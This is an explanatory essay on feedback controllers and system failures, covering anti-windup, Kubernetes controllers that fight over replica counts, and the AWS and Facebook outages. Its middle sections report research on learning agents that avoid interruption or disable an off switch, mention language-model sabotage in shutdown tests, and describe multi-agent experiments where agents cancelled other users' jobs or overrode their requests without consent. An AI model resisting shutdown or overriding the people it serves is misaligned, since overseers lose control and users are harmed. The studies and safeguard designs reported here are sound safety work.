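| Passes since the block ended | Replicas without anti-windup | Replicas with anti-windup |
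|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 16 | 9.25 |
| 2 | 13 | 9.63 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.81 |

The same device lets a person take over by hand and give control back without a jolt. While the person is in charge, v follows the manual setting and u follows v.

A Kubernetes replica controller avoids wind-up in a different way, by storing no correction. It counts the pods again on each pass, so if three are missing when it resumes, it creates three, however long the pause lasted. A program that queued the order "add three pods" on every blocked pass would create thirty after ten blocked passes.

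### Backlogs that prevent their own completion

The lease manager had a different problem. Its tasks were all legitimate, but there were too many to finish. Suppose 1,000 jobs are waiting when a server resumes, and each needs half a second of processing. The server splits its processing time equally among them, so all would finish together after 500 seconds. But each job times out after 300 seconds, when it is only 60 per cent complete. The server then discards the work and the jobs start again, so none ever finishes.

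If engineers admit only 400 jobs at a time, each group takes 200 seconds and finishes within the 300-second limit. Two groups of 400 and one of 200 clear the whole backlog in 500 seconds. Only the order of the work changes. The cutoff in this example is 600 jobs per group, which take exactly 300 seconds. Each job's clock must also start when the server admits it, or later groups would time out while waiting.

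Researchers call this kind of breakdown a metastable failure. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines it as a temporary failure whose effect persists after its cause has gone. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues reproduced one in a small simulation in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026). A server could answer 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. A second program repeated any request that had gone unanswered for four steps. The system recovered after a mild surge in demand. After a more severe surge, the backlog kept growing even when demand had returned to 30, because the server was using its capacity to answer repeats of requests it had already served.

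The standard response is to turn some customers away, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the fault lies in scheduling. In their example, it is enough to wait longer before each successive repeat of a request, or to serve original requests before repeats. Engineers seldom have these options during a live failure. Incident reports repeatedly show that only drastic measures, such as a restart or cutting off communication, end such a failure.

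So restarting a controller can fix it, provided the restart clears its queue. If AWS's engineers had paused the lease manager and kept its pending work, it would have resumed in the same state of collapse. Clearing a queue is harmless when the controller can work out again what needs doing by observing the system, but work is lost if the queue holds the only copy, as happened with messages at Reddit when engineers restarted the queue system.

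### Safe interruptibility in learning agents

The controllers described so far do not learn, so an interruption cannot change how they respond to the next one. A reinforcement learning agent, which adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward, may learn to act differently because people keep stopping it.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrate this with a warehouse robot. It can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Counting only the reward for the job itself, carrying yields 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The shutdowns were meant to keep it dry, but they also taught it to avoid its main task. An agent in a similar position might learn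 to disable its stop button.

Their solution has two parts. First, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's behaviour, instead of appearing to it as an event in the world. If π is the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing actions), the policy it actually follows is

θ·I·π_INT + (1 − θ·I)·π

Here π_INT is the forced behaviour, such as standing still. I is a number between 0 and 1 that represents whether the current situation requires an interruption, and θ is the probability that a required interruption succeeds.

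Second, they define what the agent should learn. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any I and any forced behaviour, some schedule of θ rising to 1 gives

V*(h) − V(h) → 0 as time goes on

The history h is everything that has happened so far, interruptions included. V*(h) is the reward that the best possible policy would collect from that point if nobody ever interrupted again, and V(h) is what the agent's own policy would collect on the same assumption. In plain terms, people may interrupt the agent many times, and it still learns to act as if each interruption were the last. (A weaker version requires only that the average difference go to zero.)

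#### Q-learning and Sarsa

Two standard learning methods give opposite results. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the long-run reward expected from taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate toward a target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)
- Sarsa: reward + γ · Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

The next situation is s′, and γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. In Sarsa's target, a′ can be a forced action, while Q-learning's target is always calculated as if the agent will be free to choose the best action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it tries every action in every situation often enough, and that Sarsa is not.

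Their counterexample for Sarsa has two states, pictured here as rooms. The agent can stay in room 1 for 0.9 per step, or move to room 2 for a reward of 1 and then earn 1 per step there. With γ = 0.5, moving is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying is worth 1.8. People can interrupt the agent only in room 2, where the forced action earns nothing. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa settles in room 1, where nobody can interrupt it. Q-learning continues to value room 2 at 2 and goes back there however often people interrupt it.

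Safe Sarsa repairs Sarsa with a small change. Its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the agent was not free to take it.

The guarantee makes the stop itself less reliable. An agent that people always interrupt in some situation never finds out what it could have done there, so the proof requires θ to stay below 1 during learning. The schedule θ = 1 − c/log t works, where t is the number of steps and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, a press of the button succeeds about 86 per cent of the time after 1,000 steps and 93 per cent after a million. A smaller c makes failures rarer, and the agent draws again at every step, so holding the button down soon works. Still, few operators of dangerous machinery would accept a button designed to fail some of the time. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

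#### Which learners disable an off switch

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to any case in which the executed action differs from the chosen one, and tested it experimentally. In one small grid world, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. Q-learning left the switch alone, as did a version of Sarsa that, like Safe Sarsa, learns from the action it would have chosen. Ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the switch, as did an evolutionary method that tries many policies and keeps those with the highest total reward.

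Such differences depend on whether a method's objective takes account of the changes people make to its actions. Earlier experimenters had attributed them to whether a method learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or about another one (off-policy). Langlois and Everitt show that this explanation fails, since only one of their two versions of Sarsa ignores interruptions, though both are on-policy.

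Ignoring those changes can lead an agent to impair itself. In a second grid world, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Agents trained with the two methods that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because both methods treat impairment, like interruption, as something that will not affect future choices. Designers can get the right behaviour in both worlds only if they decide beforehand which changes the agent should learn about.

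Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic, computable world. This counts against the view that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being stopped. The proof shows that an agent that does not resist is possible, but not that ordinary training produces one. They say it is unclear whether methods that search directly for good policies can easily be made safely interruptible. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a further problem in groups, where interrupting individual agents may change the policy they all learn together.

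Announced stops are also an open problem. If people interrupt an agent every night at 2 AM for an hour, it should first bring its current task to a point where a break does little harm. An agent that acts as if no interruption will come again might start a two-hour job at 1:55. The definition covers what an agent learns from being stopped but omits much of what makes resuming safe.

#### How far learning resembles wind-up

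After an interruption, the excess in u distorts what a wound-up controller does next, and lowered estimates do the same to a Sarsa agent. Both remedies keep the interruption out of the stored quantity, but they work in opposite directions. Anti-windup feeds what actually happened back to the controller, which then stops calculating as if its commands had taken effect. Safe Sarsa instead replaces what actually happened with what the agent would have done, so that the agent learns as if its choices had taken effect.

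Wind-up and learning differ in their effect on later stops. The 15 stored units make resuming unsafe because the controller pushes too hard for a few passes, but then they drain away. They don't record who blocked the controller or under what circumstances, and blocking it a second time is just as easy. Sarsa's estimates attach the lost reward to the situations in which people interrupt, and the agent avoids those situations for as long as interruptions there remain likely. This can prevent the next stop from taking effect. In the example with two rooms, the agent stays permanently out of reach of the button.

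*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) treats the problem of agents that learn to avoid interruption as one part of corrigibility. An agent that does not learn to avoid interruption could still undermine other attempts to correct it.

### Safeguards at Google and Cloudflare

Google now uses AI agents in site reliability engineering (SRE), its discipline for keeping services running, to diagnose and repair faults. Under the rules in *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, any action an agent performs "must be highly interruptible", and automatic circuit breakers and rate limits must halt runaway loops. One agent, AI Operator, has worked on thousands of incidents. It repairs minor faults on its own but needs a person's approval for critical operations.

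AI Operator cannot change the running services directly. It sends each proposed action to a separate control program, which does a trial run, checks that the action relates to an open incident and looks for conflicting actions. If the risk seems high, the program withholds permission and refers the action to an engineer. The program also has a "Red Button" that lets engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act without approval.

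This arrangement follows the Singapore Consensus's advice to put shutdown mechanisms outside an agent's reasoning. It offers some protection against the kind of sabotage that language models have shown in shutdown tests, because an agent that learned to resist interruptions would still have to get past a program that does not learn. Resuming a paused action needs as much care as starting one, because the trial run and the search for conflicts describe the services as they were before the pause. Their results can go out of date, as the Enactor's check did.

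Engineers also need to be able to reach the off switch during an outage. Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, uses its own security products to control access to its systems. A network-wide outage could therefore lock its engineers out of the tools they needed to end it. Cloudflare had emergency routes, but only a handful of people could use them, and they gave access to few tools. After two global outages in November and December 2025, the company built backup authorisation for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts and proxies.

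Howard notes that engineers cannot be sure a separate emergency route will work if they seldom use it. Using the same route for everyday changes and emergencies keeps it tested, but then one fault can disable both, as AWS found when its repair tools needed the broken Enactor. Cloudflare kept its emergency routes separate and practised using them, first in small teams and then, on 7 April 2026, in a drill with more than 200 staff.

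## Controllers with conflicting objectives

When two controllers try to hold the same quantity to different targets, each responds to the other's changes as a disturbance and reverses them. An engineer who finds a controller undoing a fix will eventually give up or switch the controller off, but two controllers will keep undoing each other's changes for as long as both are running.

The visible effect of a conflict between two controllers depends on how their actions combine. When the actions add together, like those of a heater and an air conditioner in one room, the controlled quantity can stay still while both controllers keep increasing their output. When each action overwrites the one before, as when two programs edit the same number, the quantity switches back and forth.

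### When efforts add together

The earlier single-controller model needs one change, which is to replace the disturbance d with the contribution of a second controller:

x = u₁ + u₂

Let x be how many degrees warmer a room is than the air outside. A heater has a target of 10, an air conditioner has a target of 4, and k is 0.25 for both:

- Heater: u₁ ← u₁ + 0.25(10 − x)
- Air conditioner: u₂ ← u₂ + 0.25(4 − x)

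The heater alone has been holding the room at 10 when someone turns on the air conditioner. The air conditioner's contribution, u₂, is negative because it removes heat.

| Passes completed | Heater, u₁ | Air conditioner, u₂ | Room, x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | −1.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 10.38 | −2.63 | 7.75 |
| 5 | 12.30 | −5.20 | 7.09 |
| 10 | 16.00 | −9.00 | 7.00 |
| 15 | 19.75 | −12.75 | 7.00 |

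The room settles at 7, halfway between the targets. At that temperature the heater has an error of 3 and the air conditioner an error of −3, so on every pass u₁ rises by 0.75 and u₂ falls by 0.75. The two changes cancel, and the temperature stays at 7. Anyone who looked only at the thermometer would think that a single controller with a target of 7 was working well.

This continues until one of the machines reaches its limit. If the heater can supply at most 20 degrees, it reaches that limit on the sixteenth pass. The air conditioner keeps increasing its output, and the room cools toward 4 degrees, with the heater supplying 20 and the air conditioner removing 16. The air conditioner reaches its target because it has spare capacity, regardless of which temperature the people in the room prefer. A heater supplying 4 degrees on its own would have produced the same temperature.

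If the air conditioner can remove only 12 degrees, the room ends up at 8 and neither machine reaches its target. Both are running at full power, so neither can respond to anything else, and if sunshine adds a degree, the room warms by a degree.

Switching off one of the two controllers ends the conflict but can itself do damage. After fifteen passes the room is at 7. If the air conditioner were switched off at that point, the heater's contribution alone would take the room to almost 20, and the heater would need several passes to bring it back down to 10.

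William Powers, who modelled human behaviour as layers of control systems, described this kind of conflict in the 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. The blog post *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) reprints the passage. Powers defined conflict as two systems controlling the same quantity at different reference levels, so that one can correct its error only by causing error in the other. Powers also claimed that "the higher the quality of the control system, the more violent and disabling" the result.

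The model bears this out. Once x has settled, each contribution changes on every pass by

k₁k₂(r₁ − r₂) / (k₁ + k₂)

With both values of k at 0.25, this comes to 0.75. Doubling both to 0.5 makes each controller correct errors faster when it works alone, but it also doubles the rate at which the two contributions move apart, to 1.5. Raising only the heater's k, from 0.25 to 0.75, moves the settling point from 7 to 8.5, closer to the heater's target, but the contributions still move apart faster than they did at the original settings, at 1.125 each. The room stuck at 8 is an example of what Powers called disabling, because both machines work but together they no longer control the temperature.

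Powers wrote about inner conflict in people and considered it the most serious malfunction of the brain short of physical damage. The arithmetic supports the mechanism but has no bearing on his psychological claim.

Two controllers can be unstable together even when their targets are equal and the formula gives zero. A controller with k = 1.2 settles quickly alone, but two of them with the same target multiply the error by 1 − 2.4, or −1.4, on each pass, so x overshoots the target by more each time.

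### When each write replaces the last

The declared number of replicas is a single value in a record. If two controllers write to it, each write replaces the previous value instead of adding to it, so there is no compromise like the 7 degrees in the room.

Suppose controller A takes a seconds to overwrite B's value, and B takes b seconds to overwrite A's. A full cycle lasts a + b seconds, and A's value is in force for b/(a + b) of the time. The faster controller's value is therefore in force most of the time, but never permanently. Neither controller's effort builds up as it does in the additive model. The switching is disruptive because each change starts or stops a program.

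In 2026, a production service caught in such a loop appeared to be crashing. *When Kubernetes controllers fight over replicas* (2026), an engineer's account dated 12 June, explains that two controllers were setting its number of replicas. One was KEDA, an autoscaler that can reduce an idle service to zero replicas to save money. The engineers had configured it to run up to three replicas, each with at most 15 requests in progress. The other was the deployment controller Argo CD, which had self-healing on, and the declaration in Git still specified one replica.

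After the service had been idle for a while, KEDA changed the count from one to zero, and Kubernetes removed the pod. Argo CD found that the count no longer matched Git and changed it back to one, so a new pod started. The service was still idle, so a few minutes later KEDA set the count to zero again. The cycle took six minutes. Argo CD's default delay before self-healing is five seconds, so the count was probably one for nearly all of that time.

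The service's logs showed a normal start every six minutes, then stopped each time without an error message. Kubernetes' records showed that each pod had a new name and a restart count of zero. A program that crashes normally restarts in the same pod, which raises the count, so the engineers worked out that something was deleting healthy pods and creating new ones.

Git already contained the correct fix, a rule that would make Argo CD ignore changes to the replica count. The rule was part of the service's Application object, which specifies the repository and cluster Argo CD should use. An engineer had installed that object by hand. Argo CD kept the resources it managed through that object in sync with Git, but no controller did the same for the object itself. KEDA's new settings therefore reached production without the rule that should have accompanied them.

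The engineers made three changes:

- They added the missing rule to the live Application object.
- They raised KEDA's minimum from zero replicas to one, because the service was about to open to the public and its first visitor should not have to wait for it to start.
- They created a parent application that keeps the Application objects themselves in line with Git.

Raising the minimum alone would have hidden the conflict while the service was idle, because both controllers would have set the replica count to one. When traffic rose, Argo CD would again have removed each replica that KEDA added. The parent application closes the gap that caused the failure, but the same question then applies to the parent, since something has to install and update it too.

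### Autoscalers and operator programs at Red Hat

Red Hat's users have reported several conflicts of this kind between an autoscaler and an operator program, the type of controller that overwrote replica counts in the Pipelines add-on. Red Hat's *webhook HPA attempt at scaling up apparently reverted by the operator* describes one that appeared only under load. In 2022 a tester created about 300 services at once on Knative Serving, a product for running services on demand. The autoscaler tried to add replicas to a busy component, but the new pods were terminating within seconds. The tester suspected the operator program, which had written to the record one second after Kubernetes' built-in controllers did. Red Hat fixed the fault in version 1.30.0.

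The operator program defaulted to two replicas. The conflict would have gone unnoticed when load was low and two were enough, but it removed capacity when the component needed it most.

In a second case, the conflict was constant but did less damage. Red Hat's *Replicas conflict between rhacs-operator and horizontal autoscaler* describes a pre-release version of a security product in February 2026. The load was low, and the autoscaler set each of three components to two replicas. The operator program kept adding a third, which ran for a few seconds before Kubernetes terminated it. For one component, the autoscaler recorded 6,525 changes in a little over 27 hours, or about one every 15 seconds. The autoscaler runs every 15 seconds by default, so it was removing an extra replica on almost every pass.

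The two replicas stayed up throughout, and the loop wasted work without interrupting the service. The only workaround the user found was to switch off the operator program, which stops the unwanted replicas but also stops the program's other maintenance work.

### An endless cycle among three controllers

Controllers can also undo one another's work without writing to the same setting. *Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2024) collects 16 Kubernetes failures caused by interactions among the parts of one controller, between controllers, or between controllers and events such as machine maintenance. The examples come from engineers' public accounts, conference talks and the official documentation. The paper observes that Kubernetes controllers share information about the cluster but have "no agreed-upon notion of a globally desired goal state".

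One of the 16, case C8, involved the scheduler, the replica controller and a descheduler, an add-on that evicts pods (removes them from their machines) when their placement no longer fits the rules. The users had asked for the number of pods to differ by at most one between any two machines, and by at most one between two types of machine, "spot" and "on-demand". Spot machines are cheaper, but the cloud provider can take them back. The users also preferred on-demand machines.

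The two spreading rules can be impossible to satisfy together. Take a cluster of three machines, one of the first type and two of the second. Five pods fit, with two on the first machine, two on the second and one on the third. A sixth pod does not:

- If each type gets three pods, the first machine holds three and one of the others holds only one, which breaks the rule about machines.
- If each machine gets two pods, the types hold two and four, which breaks the rule about types.

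The scheduler treated the placement rules as preferences and placed every pod even when that broke a rule, but the descheduler enforced them strictly. It evicted pods, the replica controller created replacements to keep the count at its target, and the scheduler placed them in a way that broke a rule again, so the descheduler evicted more pods. The replica controller's target had nothing to do with where pods ran, but the cycle could not have continued without the replacements.

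Liu and colleagues' program, Kivi, searches for such failures before a configuration is deployed. It uses model checking, which explores every state that a simplified model of a system can reach. In the model, shared variables hold the state of the pods and machines, and each controller or type of event is a separate process. A model checker called SPIN tries the processes in every possible order, because a failure may occur only if, for example, a machine breaks down just before an eviction. If an order leads to a violation, Kivi outputs the sequence of steps. In a 2023 draft of their paper, Liu and colleagues say that Kivi reports an endless cycle when eviction and redeployment alternate three times in a row. Some of these cycles might eventually stop, but the researchers think three repeats are enough to justify a warning.

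The number of possible states grows so fast that checking even a medium-sized cluster directly took too long. Kivi therefore starts with the smallest possible cluster and gradually adds machines and pods. The researchers modelled eight of the 16 failures, and every violation appeared in a cluster of at most three machines and six pods. Case C8 was originally reported in a larger cluster, with five machines and at least ten pods. Most checks finished within 100 seconds and all within 25 minutes.

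The team also reproduced seven of the eight failures on small emulated clusters, leaving out one that involved an operating-system crash. In case C8, Kivi exposed a flaw in the descheduler, which checks each spreading rule separately. If it checked them together, it could detect that no arrangement satisfies both and would evict nothing. The project's maintainers confirmed the flaw.

The small sizes suggest that these conflicts come from the rules and not from the complexity of a large cluster. The evidence is limited to eight failures that engineers chose to publicise. Liu and colleagues accept that some problems appear only at scale, such as an application failing only under a very large number of simultaneous requests. Kivi covers just six controllers and omits details such as error handling. Even so, it makes Nolan's view that nobody can work out all the interactions between such systems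 look a little too pessimistic, at least for a few controllers whose rules someone has written down.

### What the remedies settle

The most direct remedy is to give each setting a single owner. When an autoscaler manages a service, the Kubernetes documentation recommends deleting the replica count from the service's declaration, because otherwise the count resets each time someone applies the declaration. Deleting the count can itself cause a failure, because a missing count defaults to one and a service with ten replicas may suddenly lose nine. Liu and colleagues' collection includes a failure of this kind. It is safer to delete the count only after the autoscaler has written its own value.

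A single owner can also settle a conflict with a fixed rule. A Kubernetes autoscaler that follows several measurements, such as processor and memory use, calculates a replica count for each and applies the largest. Its developers decided in advance that too many replicas are better than too few.

A system that records ownership can detect conflicts between owners. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* describes how the API server records which program or person manages each field of a record. If another program tries to apply a different value, the API server rejects the request and reports a conflict. The second program can then force its value through and take over the field, give up its claim to the field, or adopt the existing value and become a joint owner.

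This protection has two large gaps. First, it covers only "apply" requests, so an ordinary "update" never fails because of a conflict. In the Red Hat case of February 2026, both controllers used updates, so the API server accepted every write, and the recorded owner alternated between them. Second, the documentation strongly recommends that controllers always force their own values. According to a blog post for developers (Kubernetes, 2022), this is because a controller "probably doesn't know what to do" when another program requires a different value.

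Strimzi (2026), a project that runs the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, uses ownership records to prevent some conflicts between programs. Its operator program used to rewrite whole records. When Kyverno, a program that enforces policies, added a note to one of them, the operator removed it, and the two could repeat this in a loop. Now the operator applies only the fields it manages, so Kyverno's note stays. If another program changes one of those fields, the operator first tries to apply its own value normally, then logs the conflict and forces the value through. Engineers can find the conflict in the log, but it can still go on indefinitely. Strimzi's design proposal says that two programs that both force the same field "will create a loop of ownership", but that this should be rare.

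Ignoring a field, as the rule in the June case did, removes one of the two controllers from the conflict, but it also removes that controller's protection against mistaken changes, as Red Hat's fix for Pipelines did. The engineer warns that the rule affects how Argo CD compares the cluster with Git, but that a synchronisation started for another reason may still overwrite the ignored field unless a second option is on.

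Alerts leave the decision to people. A Red Hat employee's request, *Alert for constantly syncing GitOps applications*, proposes a warning whenever Argo CD synchronises an application more than five times in 30 minutes. According to the request, self-healing can make some objects change every few minutes, which loads the API server and may repeatedly redeploy parts of the system. The threshold is hard to choose. A six-minute cycle produces about five synchronisations in half an hour, so the June case might not have triggered the warning. An alert on changes would also miss the additive form, where the reading barely moves, so engineers would have to monitor each controller's output instead.

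### Conflict through a shared resource

All four remedies concern who may write to a setting, but two controllers can conflict even when they share no settings. Suppose a cluster has room for ten pods and runs two services, each with its own autoscaler. One autoscaler calculates that its service needs eight replicas, and the other calculates six. Each changes only its own service's replica count, so the API server has no ownership conflict to report, neither controller has a field to ignore, and neither count keeps changing. Four pods remain pending for lack of room, and which four may depend on the order in which the pods reached the scheduler.

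To settle this, someone has to decide which service matters more, and neither autoscaler's target contains that information. Adding machines postpones the decision but can lead to runaway scaling. Kubernetes lets users give pods priorities so that the scheduler can evict less important ones to make room, but this depends on the priorities being correct. In another failure that Liu and colleagues collected, engineers had not set the priorities of their production pods correctly, and a new deployment with a higher priority displaced all of those pods.

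AI agents that work for different people have the same problem when they share a budget or a calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinating agent that served all the users with a separate agent for each user, across 77 scenarios and five language models. The separate agents could usually exchange messages. No agent's instructions included a goal for the group.

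In one set of scenarios, four to 16 researchers each had an agent submit jobs overnight, and the jobs together needed more computing budget than the group had. In one example, the jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that language models process) and the budget was 100 million. Paliskara and colleagues scored each arrangement by the total value of the jobs it completed, as a percentage of the best possible total.

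| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for all users | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

Some of the agents' behaviour resembled that of conflicting controllers. When agents edited a shared cart or reservation for group food orders and travel bookings, at least one made a change against another user's explicit request in 65 to 77 per cent of runs. In the computing scenarios, agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so less than once per run on average, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so the group benefited while particular users lost out.

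In other ways the agents behaved differently from controllers. Two controllers in conflict keep pushing until they reach their limits, but many of the agents did nothing. As the computing teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Powers's rule does not fit the agents neatly either, since Opus 5 outscored Sonnet 5 but interfered less.

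The most effective remedies in the computing scenarios supplied the missing ranking. Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, and told it to rank the jobs by value. Teams with a lead outperformed even the coordinator in groups of four and eight users. In a similar test, four users' agents competed to merge software changes before a deadline. Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one.

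For the orders and bookings, the user's special request had almost always reached the agent that completed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not yet read the message. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts and blocked checkout until the agent had read everything. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 per cent of reruns with the block and 46 per cent without it. Restricting checkout to a lead agent made almost no difference.

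Like the repair that AWS's DNS Enactor needed, this check involves reexamining the situation immediately before a write. But it works for a different reason, because a language model can often change the order to fit another user's request after reading it. A controller that learns of a conflict cannot work out a compromise, so the Kubernetes guidance is for controllers to force their values.

The comparison with a coordinator does not isolate the effect of conflicting goals, because the coordinator also sees every user's information in one place. In a scenario where agents booked urgent clinic appointments, separate agents from three models scored within four percentage points of the coordinator when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call. When the facts arrived over several calls, the gap for those models grew to between 15 and 36 points. When told to book firmly and to act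 on information from relatives, the teams of both Claude models scored higher than their coordinators. The researchers also used Claude models to judge whether agents had consented to interference, and did not check those judgments against human judgments.

Agents can conflict over a shared resource even when they have the same kind of goal and the same information. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a routing tip with a warning that others might follow it. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched.

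Paliskara and colleagues caution that shared workspaces will not always have a team lead. One remedy that needs no lead is to make similar agents behave differently. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete eight jobs if they spread their requests well. With the model Sol, giving each agent in a group a different number raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.00 to 7.25, while giving them all the same number lowered it to 5.12. Different numbers did not help the Haiku agents, which all chose the same option in every version of the test.

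## Controllers that use ever more resources to reach their target

A controller can exhaust a shared resource even when its target is modest and no other controller opposes it. A declared state such as "two copies of every file" limits what the controller should achieve, but not the resources it may use. This rarely matters when the controller can reach its target, because the error soon falls to zero and the controller stops. If it can't, each failed attempt leads to another, and the total effort grows as long as the controller runs. This growth accelerates if the attempts use up what they need to succeed. Wind-up also comes from a persistent error, but its effort accumulates inside the controller instead of falling on the rest of the system.

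### The AWS storage outage of April 2011

Amazon's Elastic Block Store (EBS) provides virtual disks, called volumes, for the virtual servers that customers rent. It keeps copies of each volume on several machines, called nodes. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011), a node that loses contact with another node holding a copy of its data treats that node as failed, searches the cluster for free space and makes a new copy there. Finding space normally takes milliseconds. Meanwhile, customers' programs cannot read or write the volume, and AWS calls such a volume "stuck". Each node is in effect a controller whose declared state is a full set of copies.

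At 12:47 AM Pacific time on 21 April 2011, engineers began upgrading the main storage network in one zone of Amazon's US East region. They meant to move traffic to another router on the same network, but sent it to a smaller backup network that could not carry it. Many nodes lost both networks at once and could not reach any other node.

After the engineers reversed the mistake and ended the network fault, the reconnected nodes all began searching at once for space to make new copies, even though the fault had not erased the old ones. They soon used up the cluster's free space, and the nodes that had found none kept searching. About 13 per cent of the zone's volumes were stuck.

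Two flaws made things worse. Nodes that found no space did not wait long enough before trying again, and a bug could crash a node while it was closing many requests at once. These crashes were very rare in normal use but became more common because the search produced so many requests. Each crash left more volumes short of a copy, which set off more searches.

The trouble spread to healthy zones through the EBS control plane, which handles customers' requests for the whole region. Requests to create volumes in the damaged zone were slow to fail and used up the control plane's capacity for all requests. Engineers blocked these requests at 2:40 AM, and the other zones recovered within ten minutes. By 5:30 AM errors were rising across the region again, as nodes repeatedly negotiated with the control plane over volumes with a missing copy. Such a volume can't return to use until the nodes and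 the control plane agree on which copy is the main one. At 8:20 AM engineers began cutting the cluster off from the control plane.

At 11:30 AM they found a way to stop nodes from contacting other nodes that had no space, and the cluster stopped getting worse. Crashes had caused another 5 per cent of the zone's volumes to get stuck, but enough other volumes had recovered that 13 per cent were still stuck in total.

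The cluster still lacked space after the search ended. EBS does not reuse a failed node until it has replaced every copy on that node, so engineers had to physically move servers from other parts of the region. The limits they had just placed on communication between nodes made it hard to add these servers to the cluster. Substantial new capacity arrived from about 2 AM on 22 April, and by 12:30 PM all but 2.2 per cent of the zone's volumes had their copies back. Some of the volumes that had their copies back remained stuck until the following afternoon, when engineers reconnected the cluster to the control plane. Engineers recovered about half of the other 2.2 per cent from backups and most of the rest from failed machines. They could not restore 0.07 per cent of the zone's volumes to a consistent state.

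AWS announced that it would keep more spare capacity, fix the crash bug and change how nodes retry. After a large interruption, nodes would wait longer between attempts and focus on reconnecting to their previous copies instead of searching for space.

### A shortage that searching cannot fix

As a small example of this failure, suppose a cluster has 200 units of free space when a network fault cuts 300 units of data off from their second copies. The cluster now needs 300 units of space for new copies. It keeps all the old copies until every new one exists, much as EBS held on to the space on failed nodes.

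The first 200 units of data take all the free space. The other 100 will never get any, because the cluster keeps the old copies until those 100 have their replacements. If each of them triggers a search once a second, the cluster handles 360,000 searches in an hour, and the error is still 100.

So far the waste is steady, but a bug like the one at AWS would make it grow. Suppose every 36,000 searches crash a node, and each crash causes 20 more units of data to lose a copy. The first crash comes after six minutes and the second five minutes later, because 120 units are now searching. After about 22 minutes there have been five crashes and 200 units are searching, twice as many as at the start.

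The shortage would end if the cluster released each old copy as soon as its replacement was complete. The first 200 replacements would free 200 units, which is enough space for the last 100. However, there would be less protection if a new copy turned out to be faulty. Reconnecting to the old copies is better still, because it needs no free space and reduces the error to zero for all 300. The declared state is two copies of everything in each case, and only the controller's response to a missing copy differs.

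### The Facebook outage of 2010

In 2010, a program that repaired settings made Facebook unreachable for about two and a half hours. The outage was the site's worst in more than four years, and Facebook explained the cause the same day.

Facebook's software kept its configuration values in a cache. When a client (a program using one of these values) found an invalid value there, it fetched a replacement from a permanent store, a cluster of databases. This could not fix the problem if the permanent copy was itself invalid. On the day of the outage, engineers changed a permanent value to one that the software treated as invalid. Every client tried to fix it, and the databases received hundreds of thousands of queries a second, far more than they could handle.

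Correcting the value did not end the outage. When a query failed, the client treated the error as another invalid value and deleted the entry from the cache, which led to more queries. This loop continued as long as the databases failed to answer some queries. To break it, engineers had to stop all traffic to the databases by turning off the site. They then let users back slowly and left the repair program off.

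Both companies' software responded to missing information as if something were damaged. An EBS node that could not reach another node treated that node as failed, and a Facebook client that could not read a value treated the value as bad. Such a mistake does little harm when one machine makes it. But a fault in something thousands of machines share can lead them all to make it at once, and their repairs then compete for the same storage space or databases.

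### An autoscaler that responded to its own replicas

An autoscaler can also create the demand it responds to. In case C1 of Liu and colleagues' collection of Kubernetes failures, the pods of one service needed far more processor time while starting than afterwards. The autoscaler treated the start-up work as demand and quickly added replicas up to the maximum allowed. Once the pods had started, it slowly removed the extra ones, which had served no real traffic. The original report involved more than 150 pods, but the researchers' model checker, Kivi, found the same fault with one machine and three pods.

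The rule behind this, as Kubernetes documents it, is

new number of replicas = current number × measured use ÷ target use, rounded up

Suppose three replicas are each using 80 per cent of their processor allowance, and the target is 50 per cent. The autoscaler calculates 3 × 80 ÷ 50 = 4.8 and sets the number of replicas to five. The two new replicas take two minutes to start, during which they use 100 per cent of their allowance and take no traffic. The table shows the number of replicas after each pass, with 15 seconds between passes and a maximum of 150 replicas.

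| Pass | Start-up use counted | Start-up use ignored |
|---|---|---|
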